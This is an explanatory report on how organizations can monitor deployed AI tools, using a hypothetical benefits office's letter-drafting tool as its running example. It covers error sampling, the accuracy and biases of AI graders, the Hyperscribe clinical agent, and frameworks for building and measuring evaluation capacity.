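*SMART*, a proposed documentation format for clinical AI, includes an example plan in which staff review a model every quarter and revalidate it if its AUC falls below 0.72 or the share of patients with the condition shifts by more than 10 percent. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) sets out a template for human oversight in which senior radiologists and safety teams have the authority to limit where a tool is used, suspend it or require the vendor to update it.

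If the benefits office found 13 errors, staff would first take the agreed precaution of reading every draft in full, then sort the errors. If most of them involve the income limit, the office can fix the reference text the tool draws on. If most are in one language, it can limit the tool to the others. If they began after the vendor's update in May, it can ask to return to the earlier model, though the vendor may no longer offer it. The office should also correct the wrong letters already sent, and grade a fresh sample before it lifts the precaution.

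The record should include the date, the version of the tool, the edition of the rules, how staff drew the sample, each grade and the decision that followed. El Filali and Bedar treat thresholds and grading criteria as part of an organization's compliance evidence, which auditors may want to see after an incident. A dated record also helps staff find the cause of a change, since a jump between the April and May samples suggests a different cause than a slow rise over a year.

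### Measuring what the checkers miss

Human reviewers overlook errors, especially rare ones, so the number they find is usually too low. The office can estimate how many they miss by planting errors. Suppose it slips 50 letters with known mistakes into a batch of 1,000 real ones, and the reviewers catch 35 of the 50, or 70 percent. If they also find 14 real errors, the estimated true number is 14 ÷ 0.7 = 20, which raises the estimated error rate from 1.4 percent to 2 percent. With only 50 planted errors, the reviewers' true catch rate could be anywhere from about 56 to 81 percent, so the estimate could reasonably be anything from 17 to 25. Staff must remove the planted letters before the batch goes out.

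The estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, and making them hard enough takes effort. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), researchers inserted 100 errors into psychology papers, but AI models caught them too easily. The researchers made harder errors by deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how a key measure was calculated. But when Fox and colleagues tried to remove a fact completely from clinical notes, 44 percent of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

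A catch rate of 70 percent may be optimistic. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI grader's assessments of teaching videos and caught only 44 percent of the planted errors, while wrongly objecting to 10 percent of the correct assessments. With a 44 percent catch rate, finding 14 errors would imply about 32 in the batch. Afterwards, the experts changed only 21 percent of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17 percent where it was right.

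### A health-records agent under continuous evaluation

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete account of a routine like this in practice. The agent, Hyperscribe, converts audio of medical consultations into structured updates to the patient's chart, such as a new diagnosis or a prescription. Canvas Medical, which employs four of the paper's nine authors, built it.

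The team started by having clinicians define a good result for each of 823 cases, 736 from real consultations and 87 synthetic. Two clinicians separately read each case's transcript and history, compared three to five versions of the chart update, and picked the best and the worst. Each then wrote a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that had to score the best version above the worst. Twenty clinicians produced 1,646 accepted rubrics. The clinicians found treatment plans the hardest to capture, and one complained that some cases came down to "a distinction without a difference."

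Every change to Hyperscribe then had to pass a test on all the cases before release. The team compared seven versions, generating about 57,000 notes, which an AI grader scored against the rubrics. The median score rose from 84 to about 95 percent. The first four versions, with new instructions, guardrails and data formats, all scored between 83 and 84 percent. The jump came with the fifth, when the team switched to newer underlying models, and the lower quartile also rose from 58 to 81 percent. So the biggest improvement came from the model vendors, and Canvas could measure it because it had the rubrics. The sixth version sent simpler steps to smaller models, which cut running costs by an estimated 20 to 30 percent without lowering the median score.

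The team also collected 107 comments between September and December 2025 from clinicians using Hyperscribe with patients. One reported that the tool had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. The engineers traced this to vague instructions about who was speaking, so they rewrote the instructions and changed the speech recognition service. Such complaints then fell to two. Other clinicians couldn't stop a paused recording without resuming it first, a problem that a rubric for written notes would not reveal. Error reports fell from 79 percent of comments in September to 30 percent in December, while positive comments rose from 14 to 45 percent.

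Shah and colleagues also monitored speed, failures and cost. Hyperscribe took a median of 8.1 seconds to process each segment of audio. In testing, 6.6 percent of attempts to write a note hit an error, but automatic retries raised the completion rate to 99.6 percent. Computing cost a total of $25,334, or about $3,600 for each new version. The clinicians spent 919 hours, most of which would not need to be repeated because the rubrics can be reused. A rubric cost about $29.50 when a clinician wrote it and about 2 cents when an AI model did.

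The evidence for steady improvement in daily use is weaker than the evidence from the test cases. The comments came from volunteers at practices that had adopted the tool early, not from a random sample of notes. The monthly percentages are consistent with counts as small as 11 of 14 comments in September and 6 of 20 in December. There was also no comparison group, so the improvement may have come from clinicians learning how to use the tool. Shah and colleagues show that a company can test every release thoroughly and act on complaints, but they didn't grade a random sample of live notes, so a hospital that buys a tool like this would still have to do that itself.

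### How much can AI graders take over?

Merad and colleagues estimate that an expert's review costs several dollars per item in fields like health care and law, while an AI grader's costs cents. The benefits office could therefore afford to have an AI grader read all 20,000 letters, but the grader's raw count is usually wrong.

Two numbers describe the grader's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of wrong letters that it flags, and specificity is the share of correct letters that it passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use them in a standard correction from 1978:

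true error rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the grader has 80 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity and flags 10 percent of letters, the corrected error rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.75, or about 6.7 percent. In 1,000 letters, about 67 are wrong, and the grader flags 53 of them and misses 13 or 14. It also flags 47 of the 933 correct letters, so nearly half of its flags are false.

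The office can learn the sensitivity and specificity only by having people grade some of the same letters, and the corrected error rate depends heavily on both. If the office estimates the specificity from 200 correct letters, the true figure could be anywhere from about 92 to 98 percent. The corrected error rate would then range from 2.8 to 10.3 percent, even if the sensitivity were known exactly.

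A high agreement rate can hide a grader's bias. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an AI grader agreed with humans on 88.3 percent of answers to legal questions. But it marked 37.9 percent of the answers wrong, while the humans marked 28 percent wrong, because it often rejected answers that were correct but incomplete. Other graders err in the opposite direction. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four AI graders judged 50 answers, and all were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians. One of them passed 16 answers that this clinician had failed and failed only one that the clinician had passed. Combining the four graders didn't make the result more valid, since they shared the same bias. An office therefore can't assume that its grader is too harsh or too lenient and adjust the scores without checking.

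AI graders are now very good at some tasks. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), they matched or beat individual human graders on two computer science exams. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), a human reviewer agreed with all 50 sampled decisions by the AI grader about answers on EU AI law, though the grader gave different decisions on two of them when researchers reran it. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, identifies a task-specific rubric as the strongest way to bring AI graders into line with human ones.

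AI graders do worse when the text they grade is also written by AI, as it is for every organization that deploys an AI tool. In *BenGER* (2026), a study of German legal reasoning, one AI grader took a test of whether it could replace a human reviewer, where 0.50 is a pass. It scored 0.60 when grading answers written by people, but 0.00 against the expert's reference grades when grading answers written by AI. Consistent scores don't guarantee accuracy either. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI graders gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with human ones, and evidence that AI graders favor their own writing.

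The clearest weakness of AI graders is in catching omissions. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with one sound note and one containing a single error. AI graders scored the flawed note lower in 79 to 94 percent of pairs when the error was something added or altered, but in only 50 to 63 percent when a fact was missing, where guessing would give 50 percent. Rewording the instructions or having the grader vote several times didn't help, but having the AI first list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one did. Even so, the best method caught only 37 percent of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6 percent of sound notes. For the benefits office, this means giving the grader a list of what each type of letter must contain and still having people look for what is missing.

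Some checks don't need an AI grader. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), a rule-based program found all 553 planted faults in research claims, while AI graders with the same evidence found about 60 percent. The office's software can calculate a deadline or an income limit from the claimant's file and compare it with the letter. The AI grader and the caseworkers can then handle the questions that need judgment, such as whether the letter answers what the person asked.

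For those questions, an AI grader is best used to extend a human sample. In the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, a method Merad and colleagues describe, the AI grades all 20,000 letters and flags 10 percent as wrong. Caseworkers then grade a random 300 of them, on which the AI also flagged 10 percent, and find 6.7 percent wrong. The AI is overcounting by 3.3 points, so the office subtracts that from the AI's overall figure. In the researchers' test on 568 conversations with AI assistants, the AI grader rated about 65 percent unsafe, while experts rated about 52 percent unsafe. Estimates corrected with 100 expert grades were reliable, but those from the AI alone were not.

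How much human work this saves depends on how closely the two sets of grades match. In one simulation with a close match (a correlation of 0.9), 500 human grades and 1,000 AI grades gave about as much information as 1,100 human grades. The office would gain much less if only 2 percent of its letters are wrong. With a grader that catches 80 percent of wrong letters and passes 95 percent of correct ones, most of the flagged letters would actually be correct, and the correlation with the caseworkers' grades would be only about 0.43. At that correlation, the monthly sample would shrink from 390 letters to roughly 320.

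The human sample also has to stay current. Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works when the share of wrong letters changes between calibration and use, whereas prediction-powered inference can become biased if the human grades come from a different period. But the correction assumes the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If the grader doesn't know about April's new income limit, it will pass letters that state the old one, and the sensitivity the office measured in March will no longer be accurate.

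## What does an organization need in order to evaluate well?

An organization needs people who know how to evaluate, and leaders, budgets, records and decision-making habits that let those people use what they know. Researchers have built several models of these requirements. The best-known ones explain how teaching employees to evaluate could change a whole organization. Another, from the Canadian federal government, describes what a capable organization looks like, which makes it easier to adapt to evaluating AI tools.

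### Why training isn't enough

Hallie Preskill and Shanelle Boyle's *A Multidisciplinary Model of Evaluation Capacity Building* (2008) has two halves. The first lists ten strategies for teaching evaluation, including training, coaching, technical assistance (tailored help from a specialist), written materials, meetings and taking part in a real evaluation. The second is about whether people apply what they learned back at work, which Preskill and Boyle call the transfer of learning. In their model, this depends on the organization's leadership, culture, systems and communication. Chaplowe, an evaluation specialist at a children's foundation, quotes their warning that if people aren't willing and able to apply what they know, "there is little chance for evaluation practice to be sustained."

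Suppose the benefits office runs a one-day workshop in which ten caseworkers learn to grade the AI tool's letters. A month later, their supervisor still judges them by how many replies they send, so an hour of grading makes them look slow. No manager has asked for the grades, and the staff who handle the vendor's contract don't know about them. The caseworkers learned how to grade the letters, but the office still isn't checking them.

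A network of US science museums and universities, which had grown to more than 550 partners by 2015, trained museum staff in team-based inquiry, a simple form of evaluation that people without an evaluation background can do themselves. In *Building Evaluation Capacity in a Complex World*, Cardiel, Pattison and colleagues studied the results over three years through interviews, surveys and documents. Nearly all the trainees gained skills and came back enthusiastic, and the method often spread through museums where leaders already valued evaluation. At other museums, trainees described resistance from leaders and no time to try it, and one said of the museum's leaders, "If they don't want it then I don't do it."

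One small science center, which the researchers call Amazing Science, never took part in the in-depth training. Its senior leaders had spent about a decade making evaluation part of normal business, for instance by discussing findings in staff meetings. After one employee heard about prototype testing at a workshop on a different subject, it quickly became routine across the center. These accounts come from people who agreed to be interviewed, and Cardiel and colleagues say that leaders' support mattered a lot but didn't always decide the outcome. Still, the comparison suggests that a supportive organization can do a lot with a little training, and that training does little without that support.

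ECB practitioners seem to know that a course by itself is weak. *We Can’t Hear You—You’re on Mute* (Castleman, Cho and colleagues, 2023) reviews 29 published cases of ECB from 2000 to 2019 that had some online element. Practitioners combined live sessions with self-paced materials in 25 of the cases and relied on the materials alone in only one. A lack of contact with other participants was a common obstacle. The review covers what practitioners did, not how well each approach worked. But a deploying organization that only emails its staff a link to an online AI course is relying on a method that ECB practitioners almost never use by itself.

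### From individual skills to better programs

Preskill and Boyle's model goes from individuals to the organization. *Evaluation capacity building in complex organizations* (Taylor-Powell and Boyd, 2008) puts the program between the two. It is about Cooperative Extension, the US service through which universities run educational programs for local communities. Labin, Duffy and colleagues (2012) also include program outcomes in their model, which they built from a synthesis of published research. Goodyear and colleagues compared the outcomes in these models, and the first two columns below follow their comparison.

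| Level | What should change | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Attitudes, knowledge, skills and behavior | A caseworker notices when a letter leaves out the right to appeal, and records it |
| Program | Design, delivery, evaluation and results | The office corrects the tool's reference text, and fewer letters leave out the right to appeal |
| Organization | Policies, leadership, culture, resources and systems | Grading is in job descriptions and the budget, and the office checks its other AI tools the same way |

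Claimants would notice a difference only at the program level. Managers can also use this level to check whether the capacity built at the other levels works in practice. If the office has trained its graders and adopted a policy but its letters are no better after a year, something between the individual and the organization isn't working.

Better programs are also the best answer to the common staff complaint that evaluation takes time away from the "real work" of delivering them. Hargraves, Buckley and Urban (2021), in *Resonance, stickiness, and the value propositions of Evaluation Capacity Building*, list this belief among the barriers to ECB. They take up an earlier call for the field to spell out what evaluation is worth to the organizations that do it. The benefits office could do this simply by counting the complaints and appeals that the checks prevent.

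The models don't clearly explain how individual learning becomes organizational change. Goodyear and colleagues acknowledge "a bit of mystery" in it. They also note that people take time to put learning into practice and that the process isn't linear, so nobody knows how long to wait before judging whether ECB has worked. Labin and colleagues gathered evidence on whether the expected outcomes occur, but their diagram shows what they expect to happen.

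Hetherington, Eschbach and Cuthbertson (2019), in *How Evaluation Capacity Building Grows Credible and Actionable Evidence*, apply both 2008 models to Extension and draw practical recommendations from them. They argue that an organization should provide evaluation specialists, money for collecting and analyzing data, time to do the work, and clear expectations for each person. They also recommend finding "evaluation champions", staff who like evaluation and can teach their colleagues. They base their argument on experience and earlier literature, and do not test whether organizations that do these things evaluate better.

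Two of their observations apply directly to AI tools. The first is that people get plenty of practice in some evaluation skills and little in others. Extension staff often hand out existing surveys but rarely write new ones. Caseworkers in the benefits office would grade letters every month but might design a sample or write a grading rubric only once a year, so the office would do better to train many people to grade and get expert help with the sample and rubric.

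Different audiences also trust different evidence. Hetherington and colleagues imagine an educator who runs a careful before-and-after test to satisfy a grant, then learns that county officials wanted stories about people the program had helped. The benefits office's finance director may want a monthly error rate, while a claimants' group may want to know what happened to the people who got wrong letters. An error rate alone wouldn't persuade that group that the office is dealing with the problem.

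### Six dimensions and four levels

The Canadian model began as a doctoral thesis, *Understanding the Dimensions of Organizational Evaluation Capacity* (Bourgeois, 2008), and Bourgeois and her supervisor, Cousins, published the final version in 2013. The thesis distinguishes evaluation capacity building (ECB) from evaluation capacity by comparing ECB to a program's activities and capacity to its results. It defines capacity as the evaluation practices visible in an organization. By that definition, a benefits office with ten trained graders who never grade anything has very little capacity.

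To build the framework, Bourgeois and Cousins reviewed the literature and interviewed four experts on evaluation in the federal government, who later commented on a draft. They then conducted 11 more interviews in which staff from four departments applied the framework to their own organizations. They borrowed the format from research on schools, where an innovation profile describes the observable steps between current practice and an ideal. The framework has six dimensions, which they divide into 19 smaller ones.

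Three of the dimensions make up the capacity to do evaluation. Human resources covers the number of evaluators, their technical and interpersonal skills, their professional development, and the quality of their leader. Organizational resources covers the budget, the data programs routinely collect, and supporting services such as procurement. Evaluation planning and activities covers the schedule of evaluations, the use of consultants, and contacts inside and outside the organization.

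The other three make up the capacity to use evaluation. Evaluation literacy is how well staff outside the evaluation unit understand evaluation and how much they take part in it. Integration with decision making is whether findings affect budgets and policies. Learning benefits are the changes that follow, such as when managers act on a recommendation, or when staff who helped with an evaluation start to question other parts of their work in the same way.

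The framework describes each of the 19 at four levels: low, developing, intermediate and exemplary. Here are two of the 19, one about doing evaluation and one about using it.

| Level | Budget (capacity to do) | Decision support (capacity to use) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The organization sets aside no money for evaluation | Nobody uses findings in decisions or asks for evaluations |
| Developing | Money comes case by case, for each new project | Decision makers give findings little weight, and the only demand comes from central agencies' requirements |
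| Intermediate | The budget is stable, but the evaluation unit shares it with groups such as audit | Program managers usually consider findings, which also affect some policy decisions |
| Exemplary | The unit has its own continuing budget, set according to its evaluation plan | Senior managers consider findings when they set budgets and policy, and all levels of the organization ask for evidence |

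An organization can be at different levels in the two columns. For example, a department with a generous, protected budget may produce excellent reports only because the central government requires them, which would make it exemplary in the left column and developing in the right. Bourgeois and Cousins found that departments' levels varied from one dimension to the next. They expect this, since the framework is meant to help an organization identify what to improve.

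The framework is detailed, but the evidence for it is limited. The departments' results matched the experts' earlier opinions of them, but the same experts had helped to write the framework and had advised on which departments to include, so some agreement was likely anyway. According to the thesis, two of the four departments were rated exemplary, one intermediate and one low, which left the developing level without an example. In the low-capacity department, the researchers couldn't find a suitable manager who used evaluations and whose view could balance the evaluators'.

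The framework also gives its 19 parts equal weight, and 13 of them are about doing evaluation. An organization that averaged its levels could therefore look strong while ignoring most of its evaluation findings. Bourgeois and Cousins acknowledge that the weights may need to differ and say that turning the framework into a scored instrument would take further work.

Many organizations also lack the evaluation unit that the framework describes. The thesis cites government figures from 2004, when 87 Canadian departments and agencies had to evaluate their programs but only 42 reported an in-house evaluation function. Most organizations that now use AI tools are probably more like the other 45, which had no permanent evaluation capacity, than like the exemplary departments.

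Organizations without a separate evaluation unit may be better at using evaluation results. Bourgeois and Cousins cite preliminary research from 2008, by Cousins and three colleagues, which found that government bodies rated higher than voluntary organizations on the capacity to do evaluation but lower on the capacity to use it. They suggest that voluntary organizations are smaller and often give evaluation work directly to managers, who then readily read the results. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from a conference paper based on ratings, and the researchers did not test it directly. If it is correct, a large agency that sets up an expert AI assurance team should worry more about whether the managers who run the tools see the test results than about the quality of the tests.

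### The six dimensions in the benefits office

The table below adapts Bourgeois and Cousins's dimensions, which weren't about AI, to the benefits office's letter-drafting tool. The entries are illustrative, and no study has tested whether offices that match the right-hand column catch more errors.

| Dimension | Low capacity to check the tool | Exemplary capacity to check the tool |
|---|---|---|
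| Human resources | Nobody's job includes checking letters, and the person who ran the purchase test has left | Several caseworkers who know the rules have hours set aside for grading, and someone on call understands sampling |
| Organizational resources | Spending on checks ended when the office signed the contract, and the system overwrites the AI's drafts | Checking has its own yearly budget, and the system keeps each draft, the letter sent and the tool's version |
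| Planning and activities | Staff look at letters only after a complaint | A written schedule covers every AI tool, with more frequent checks for riskier ones and extra checks after any change in the rules or the model |
| Evaluation literacy | Managers still quote the 96 percent from the purchase test | Caseworkers know the tool's usual mistakes, and managers know what a sample of 300 can and can't show |
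| Integration with decisions | Results go into a folder, and the office renews the contract without reading them | A bad result triggers a response that managers agreed beforehand, and contract renewals require recent results |
| Learning benefits | The same mistake keeps coming back | Staff fix the cause of each common mistake, and they begin sampling letters that people wrote too |

The Canadian interviewees talked about human resources more than any other dimension, but evaluation can take little staff time. Grading the monthly sample of 390 letters takes roughly a fifth of one full-time job. Giving those hours to a single person would be risky, though. In the museum network, two colleagues had trained in team-based inquiry, but one left when the other had used it only once, as a test, and there was never time to train someone else. Cardiel and colleagues found that teams coped better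 with departures when several members had overlapping skills as well as different backgrounds.

The AI tool makes the second dimension easier than it is for most programs. A job-training charity that wants to know whether its graduates found work has to ask them, whereas every letter already exists as a file. The office only has to keep the evidence. If the system saves just the final letter, nobody can later tell whether a mistake came from the tool or from the caseworker who edited the draft.

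Planning needs the most adjustment. The exemplary department in the Canadian framework has a five-year evaluation plan and updates it every year. In the benefits office, the income limit, the vendor's model and the mix of languages all changed between April and the end of the summer. A yearly update would miss these changes, so the office needs to plan monthly and run extra checks when such events occur. Two other parts of this dimension carry over almost unchanged. The exemplary plan includes a review of the evaluation unit itself, which the office could do by planting errors and measuring how many its graders miss. The plan also ranks evaluations by risk. A tool that drafts letters about stopped payments should get more attention than one that schedules meetings.

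The framework also covers the use of consultants. At the low level, an organization contracts out all its evaluation work, and its own staff only manage the contracts. At the exemplary level, staff and consultants share the work, and the consultants bring specific expertise. A benefits office that relies on its vendor's quarterly accuracy report would be at the low level, however good the report was. It could instead hire a statistician to design the sample and have its own caseworkers do the grading. The caseworkers would learn how the tool fails, and the office could still check its letters after the statistician's contract ended.

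Unlike the skill of evaluating, evaluation literacy matters most for people who don't do evaluations. A manager who doesn't know that checking 300 letters gives only a rough estimate of the error rate may panic when it rises from 2 to 3 percent, or relax when it falls to 1.5. Either reaction would make the checks less useful, even if the graders did everything right.

Integrating evaluation with decisions depends largely on whether evaluators can reach someone with the power to stop the tool. In Canadian departments at the exemplary level, evaluators have ready access to the deputy head, the official who runs the department, while at the low level the deputy head tends to delegate responsibility for evaluation. In the benefits office, the equivalent of ready access is that the person who runs the monthly check can reach, on the same day, someone with the authority to require a full reading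 of every draft or switch the tool off.

Bourgeois and Cousins think an organization that is new to evaluation may reasonably care more about the capacity to do it, and turn to the capacity to use it once its systems are in place. That order suits a department whose first evaluation report is a year away, but it works poorly for the benefits office, which sends out 20,000 letters during its first month of checking and may find a serious problem in the first sample. Agreeing first on a threshold and a response takes one meeting, while building a skilled team of graders could take a year.

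### Groups of organizations and changing plans

All of these models describe a single organization. Goodyear and colleagues at the Education Development Center, a US nonprofit, have done ECB in more than 50 programs and found that the models fit their work poorly. Most of their projects involve a federal agency that funds many separate grantees, each with its own staff, evaluators and version of a similar project. The grantees and the funder learn from one another, but the models' diagrams mostly show learning going from a provider to a client.

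They also say that their practice is responsive, while models usually either describe or prescribe a set course. They often changed their plans for building evaluation capacity once they learned what people already knew or when a funder's demands shifted. They set out to design a better model in their article but gave up because it would have reflected the quirks of their own projects.

In one of those projects, it was the funder that lacked capacity, which a model of a single organization can miss because it treats the funder mostly as background, a source of goals and money. Goodyear and colleagues set out to help grassroots groups that work to prevent substance misuse prove to a funder's expert panels that their programs worked. Many of the groups turned out to have sound evaluations already, but they had used methods the panels didn't recognize, such as ethnography, the close observation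 of a community over time. So the team taught the panels instead.

Goodyear and colleagues did not review the Canadian framework, but the objection applies to it too, since each department rates only itself. The framework gives credit for outside contacts, such as professional associations and evaluators in other departments, but only as a help to the department's own evaluators.

The criticism matters for AI tools because many organizations use the same product. Suppose ten benefits offices use the same letter-drafting tool under the same national rules. If they pooled their results, each would need to grade only about 39 letters a month (a little over three hours' work) for a combined sample of 390. Together they would have a good chance of noticing that a new model had doubled the error rate everywhere. But a single office could learn almost nothing from 39 letters about a problem of its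 own, such as an outdated local reference text. Performance can vary greatly between sites, as it did for the Epic sepsis model across hospitals. So the offices would also need some local grading, concentrated on whatever differs between them.

The museum network worked partly in this way. It surveyed all its partners every year, and local teams could use the results to answer their own questions without designing a survey. For AI tools, one office might similarly maintain a grading rubric and a set of test questions for the others to reuse. The six dimensions would then describe the group as well as each office, and a small charity with no statistician could belong to a group that has one.

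## How can an organization measure its evaluation capacity?

Most instruments for measuring evaluation capacity rely on staff to rate themselves and their employer. This makes them inexpensive to use, but researchers have rarely checked whether organizations with high scores produce better evaluations. *Capturing Evaluation Capacity* (2024), a literature review, found 16 instruments (checklists, rubrics and questionnaires) in 20 studies.

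### The main instruments

The *Evaluation Capacity Assessment Instrument (ECAI)*, by Taylor-Ritzler, Suarez-Balcazar and colleagues (2013), contains 68 statements that staff of social programs rate from 1 to 4. The statements cover eight components in three groups.

| Group | Components | Example statement |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Awareness, motivation, competence | I know how to analyze evaluation information |
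| The organization | Leadership, learning climate, resources | "Staff errors lead to teachable moments rather than criticisms" |
| The work | Mainstreaming (evaluation as part of the job), use of results | "I am able to integrate evaluation activities into my daily work practices" |

An organization averages the answers for each component, works on the weakest ones, then repeats the questionnaire to see whether the work helped. In the validation study, 169 people filled in the questionnaire, and only 11 percent were frontline practitioners. Version 1 includes the statement "I provide effective leadership," so managers rate themselves and caseworkers have no sensible answer.

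The Evaluation Capacity Assessment Instrument (ECAI) is the most commonly used scale, according to Ngai, Cheung and colleagues in *Validating the evaluation capacity scale among practitioners in non-governmental organizations*. They thought its 68 items were too many for most respondents, so they wrote a 17-item scale for charity staff in Hong Kong. Respondents rate from 1 to 5 how much they have applied each item, such as assessing needs or presenting findings to the press, in their work.

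*Evaluering i danske kommuner* (2008), by the consultancy Rambøll Management, mapped the evaluation capacity of Danish municipalities. *Measuring evaluation capacity* (Nielsen, Lemire and Skov, 2011) presented a model and a measurement tool for public sector organizations. It examined the tool's face validity (whether the questions look right), content validity (whether they cover the whole idea) and construct validity (whether the answers fit what the theory predicts).

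Canadian researchers have produced several instruments for measuring evaluation capacity. In *Measuring Organizational Evaluation Capacity in the Canadian Federal Government* (2013), Bourgeois, Toews and colleagues turned the six-dimension framework into a self-assessment for federal organizations. Gagnon, Aubry, Cousins and colleagues (2018) validated another instrument, the Evaluation Capacity in Organizations Questionnaire.

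El Hassar designed an evaluation capacity instrument specifically for organizations that work with young children in Alberta (*Development and Validation of an Evaluation Capacity Instrument*). El Hassar, Poth and colleagues describe the resulting Evaluation Capacity Needs Assessment tool, which covers the strengths and gaps of individuals and organizations (*Toward an Evidence-Based Approach to Building Evaluation Capacity*, 2021). They tested it with factor analysis, which checks whether answers cluster into the groups the designers intended, and with structural equation modelling, which checks whether those groups relate to one another as expected.

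Designing a scale for one setting is a reasonable precaution, because a scale that works in one place may not work in another. A contributor to an American Evaluation Association (2026) newsletter notes that many existing scales have not been validated, or have been validated only in Western countries.

### What the validation studies tested

*Capturing Evaluation Capacity* reports generally acceptable results for face, content and construct validity, and for internal consistency, which is how closely a person's answers to related items agree. The Hong Kong scale scored 0.92 out of 1 for internal consistency before training. But a high score doesn't show that the answers are true, because the score also rises when some people overrate all their skills and others don't.

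None of the 20 studies tested whether people give the same answers when they fill in the form again a few weeks later. This is a serious gap for an instrument like the ECAI, which is meant for use before and after evaluation capacity building. If an office's average rises from 2.8 to 3.1, its managers can't tell whether capacity improved or scores drift that much anyway. Training may also change how people judge themselves. A caseworker who has just learned how sampling works might realize how little she knew and give herself a lower score.

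The studies also did not test whether two assessors would give the same organization the same rating. This matters most for rubrics like the one in the Canadian framework, where one assessor might rate an organization "developing" and another might rate it "intermediate."

Only two studies tested predictive validity, meaning whether scores predict something that happens later. Ngai and colleagues also report predictive validity, but their test was weak. They compared 226 people who took a two-month course and a mentored placement with 213 colleagues who didn't. Afterwards, the trained group rated itself higher on all three parts of the scale. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that training accounted for about 14 percent of the remaining variation in mindset scores, but only about 3 percent in the scores for carrying out evaluations and for communicating them. Attitudes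 therefore changed much more than reported practice, and the researchers didn't examine any evaluations the trainees went on to do. Ngai and colleagues acknowledge that the scale also leaves out whether organizations use findings in decisions.

Bourgeois and Cousins compared their departments' levels with an outside opinion, but the experts who gave it had helped to shape the framework. A better test would compare scores with the quality of the evaluations an organization produces. *Relational Systems Evaluation rubrics as tools for building and measuring evaluation capacity* describes one of the few tools that don't use self-report. Assessors score the documents that people produce after ECB, such as evaluation plans and logic models, which are diagrams of how a program's activities should lead to its results. In the benefits office, an assessor could read the grading rubric and the sampling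 plan instead of asking caseworkers whether they know how to write them. These documents still wouldn't show whether anyone carried out the plan.

The same problem affects a neighboring field. *Measuring capacity to use evidence-based interventions in community-based organizations*, a review of that field's research, found 48 articles that measured capacity, of which 11 gave any data on how well the measure worked.

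### Averages and single respondents

Suppose a department is exemplary (4) on all 13 parts of the Canadian framework that concern doing evaluation and low (1) on all 6 that concern using it. Its average is (13 × 4 + 6 × 1) / 19 = 3.05, slightly above intermediate, although it makes little use of its findings. Giving the two halves equal weight lowers the average to 2.5, but still doesn't show that the department is strong in one half and weak in the other. Reporting a separate score for each half would show this.

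Relying on one respondent causes a different problem, because a well-informed person may describe the official policy accurately without knowing whether staff follow it. *Exploring evidence use and capacity for health services management and planning* studied Swiss health administrations with a 23-question interview designed for one person who can speak for the whole organization. The hospital survey of predictive AI also relied on one form per hospital, and many forms had "don't know" answers about checks.

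Taylor-Ritzler and colleagues advise giving the ECAI to as many people as possible and looking at the spread of the answers as well as the average. Suppose five managers in the benefits office give the learning climate a 4 and five caseworkers give it a 2. The average is 3, the same as if all ten had chosen 3, but the standard deviation is about 1 instead of 0. The managers should find out why the caseworkers disagree before they plan any training.

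### Improvement or accountability

Bourgeois and Cousins recommend that organizations use a capacity profile for their own development, not to meet demands for accountability. They say little about why, noting only that the same applies to the innovation profiles on which they modeled the framework, but their interviews suggest one reason. Participants said the framework helped them document what resources they needed. An evaluation unit asking for money benefits from a low rating, but it would benefit from a high one if head office used the ratings to judge it. Units can easily shift their self-ratings in either direction because nobody checks them against anything.

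Fear can also make the exercise less useful. John Mayne, an evaluation specialist, warns in *Building an Evaluative Culture for Effective Evaluation and Results Management* (2008) that people are less likely to learn from evaluation if they think its main purpose is to check up on them. Caseworkers who expect punishment for a low score have little reason to admit that they have never graded a letter, even though that is what the office most needs to know.

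A third reason is the lack of reliability tests. Without them, nobody knows whether two assessors would agree, so a department might move up a level just because a different person filled in the form. That mistake is easy to correct in an internal discussion, but it does more damage when the level determines a budget or appears in a published ranking.

### Readiness for a particular AI tool

Some organizations use AI maturity models, which rate an organization's general ability to adopt AI. Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, consider these too broad for decisions about a particular system. A ministry can be ready for AI in general but lack the trained staff or legal permission that one tool requires. Their framework, Institutional Alignment Readiness, therefore assesses whether an institution is ready for one system at one scale of use. The last column below applies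 its five dimensions to the benefits office.

| Dimension | What reviewers look for | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional and operational compatibility | An approval process, trained operators, a fit with daily work | Caseworkers have time to read drafts before sending them |
| Data ecosystem maturity | Accessible data that represent the people served | The test questions cover every language claimants use |
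| Human oversight capacity | Qualified reviewers with authority to override the tool | A caseworker can reject a draft and knows whom to tell |
| Fiscal sustainability | Money for upkeep after the pilot | The budget pays for grading in the second year |
| Regulatory alignment readiness | A legal basis, consent, a way to contest results | The office may lawfully send claimants' data to the vendor |

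Legara and colleagues drew the framework from two projects in a national school system. The first estimates young children's body measurements from photographs so schools can refer children who may need help. The team collected its first data and built an early model within two months. Extending data collection to more schools took over another six months, because the team had to negotiate approval and access at many sites and work around the school calendar. About a dozen schools have used the system. The team chose not to expand faster because the training data still covered too narrow a range of schools.

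The second project, still a limited pilot, analyzes recordings of children reading aloud for early signs of learning difficulties. The team began with a different project but abandoned it because the necessary data weren't available. Before wider use, internal reviewers required limits on who could see a child's risk score, a comparison with existing screening, safeguards against stigmatizing labels, and a plan for continuing the work when leaders changed.

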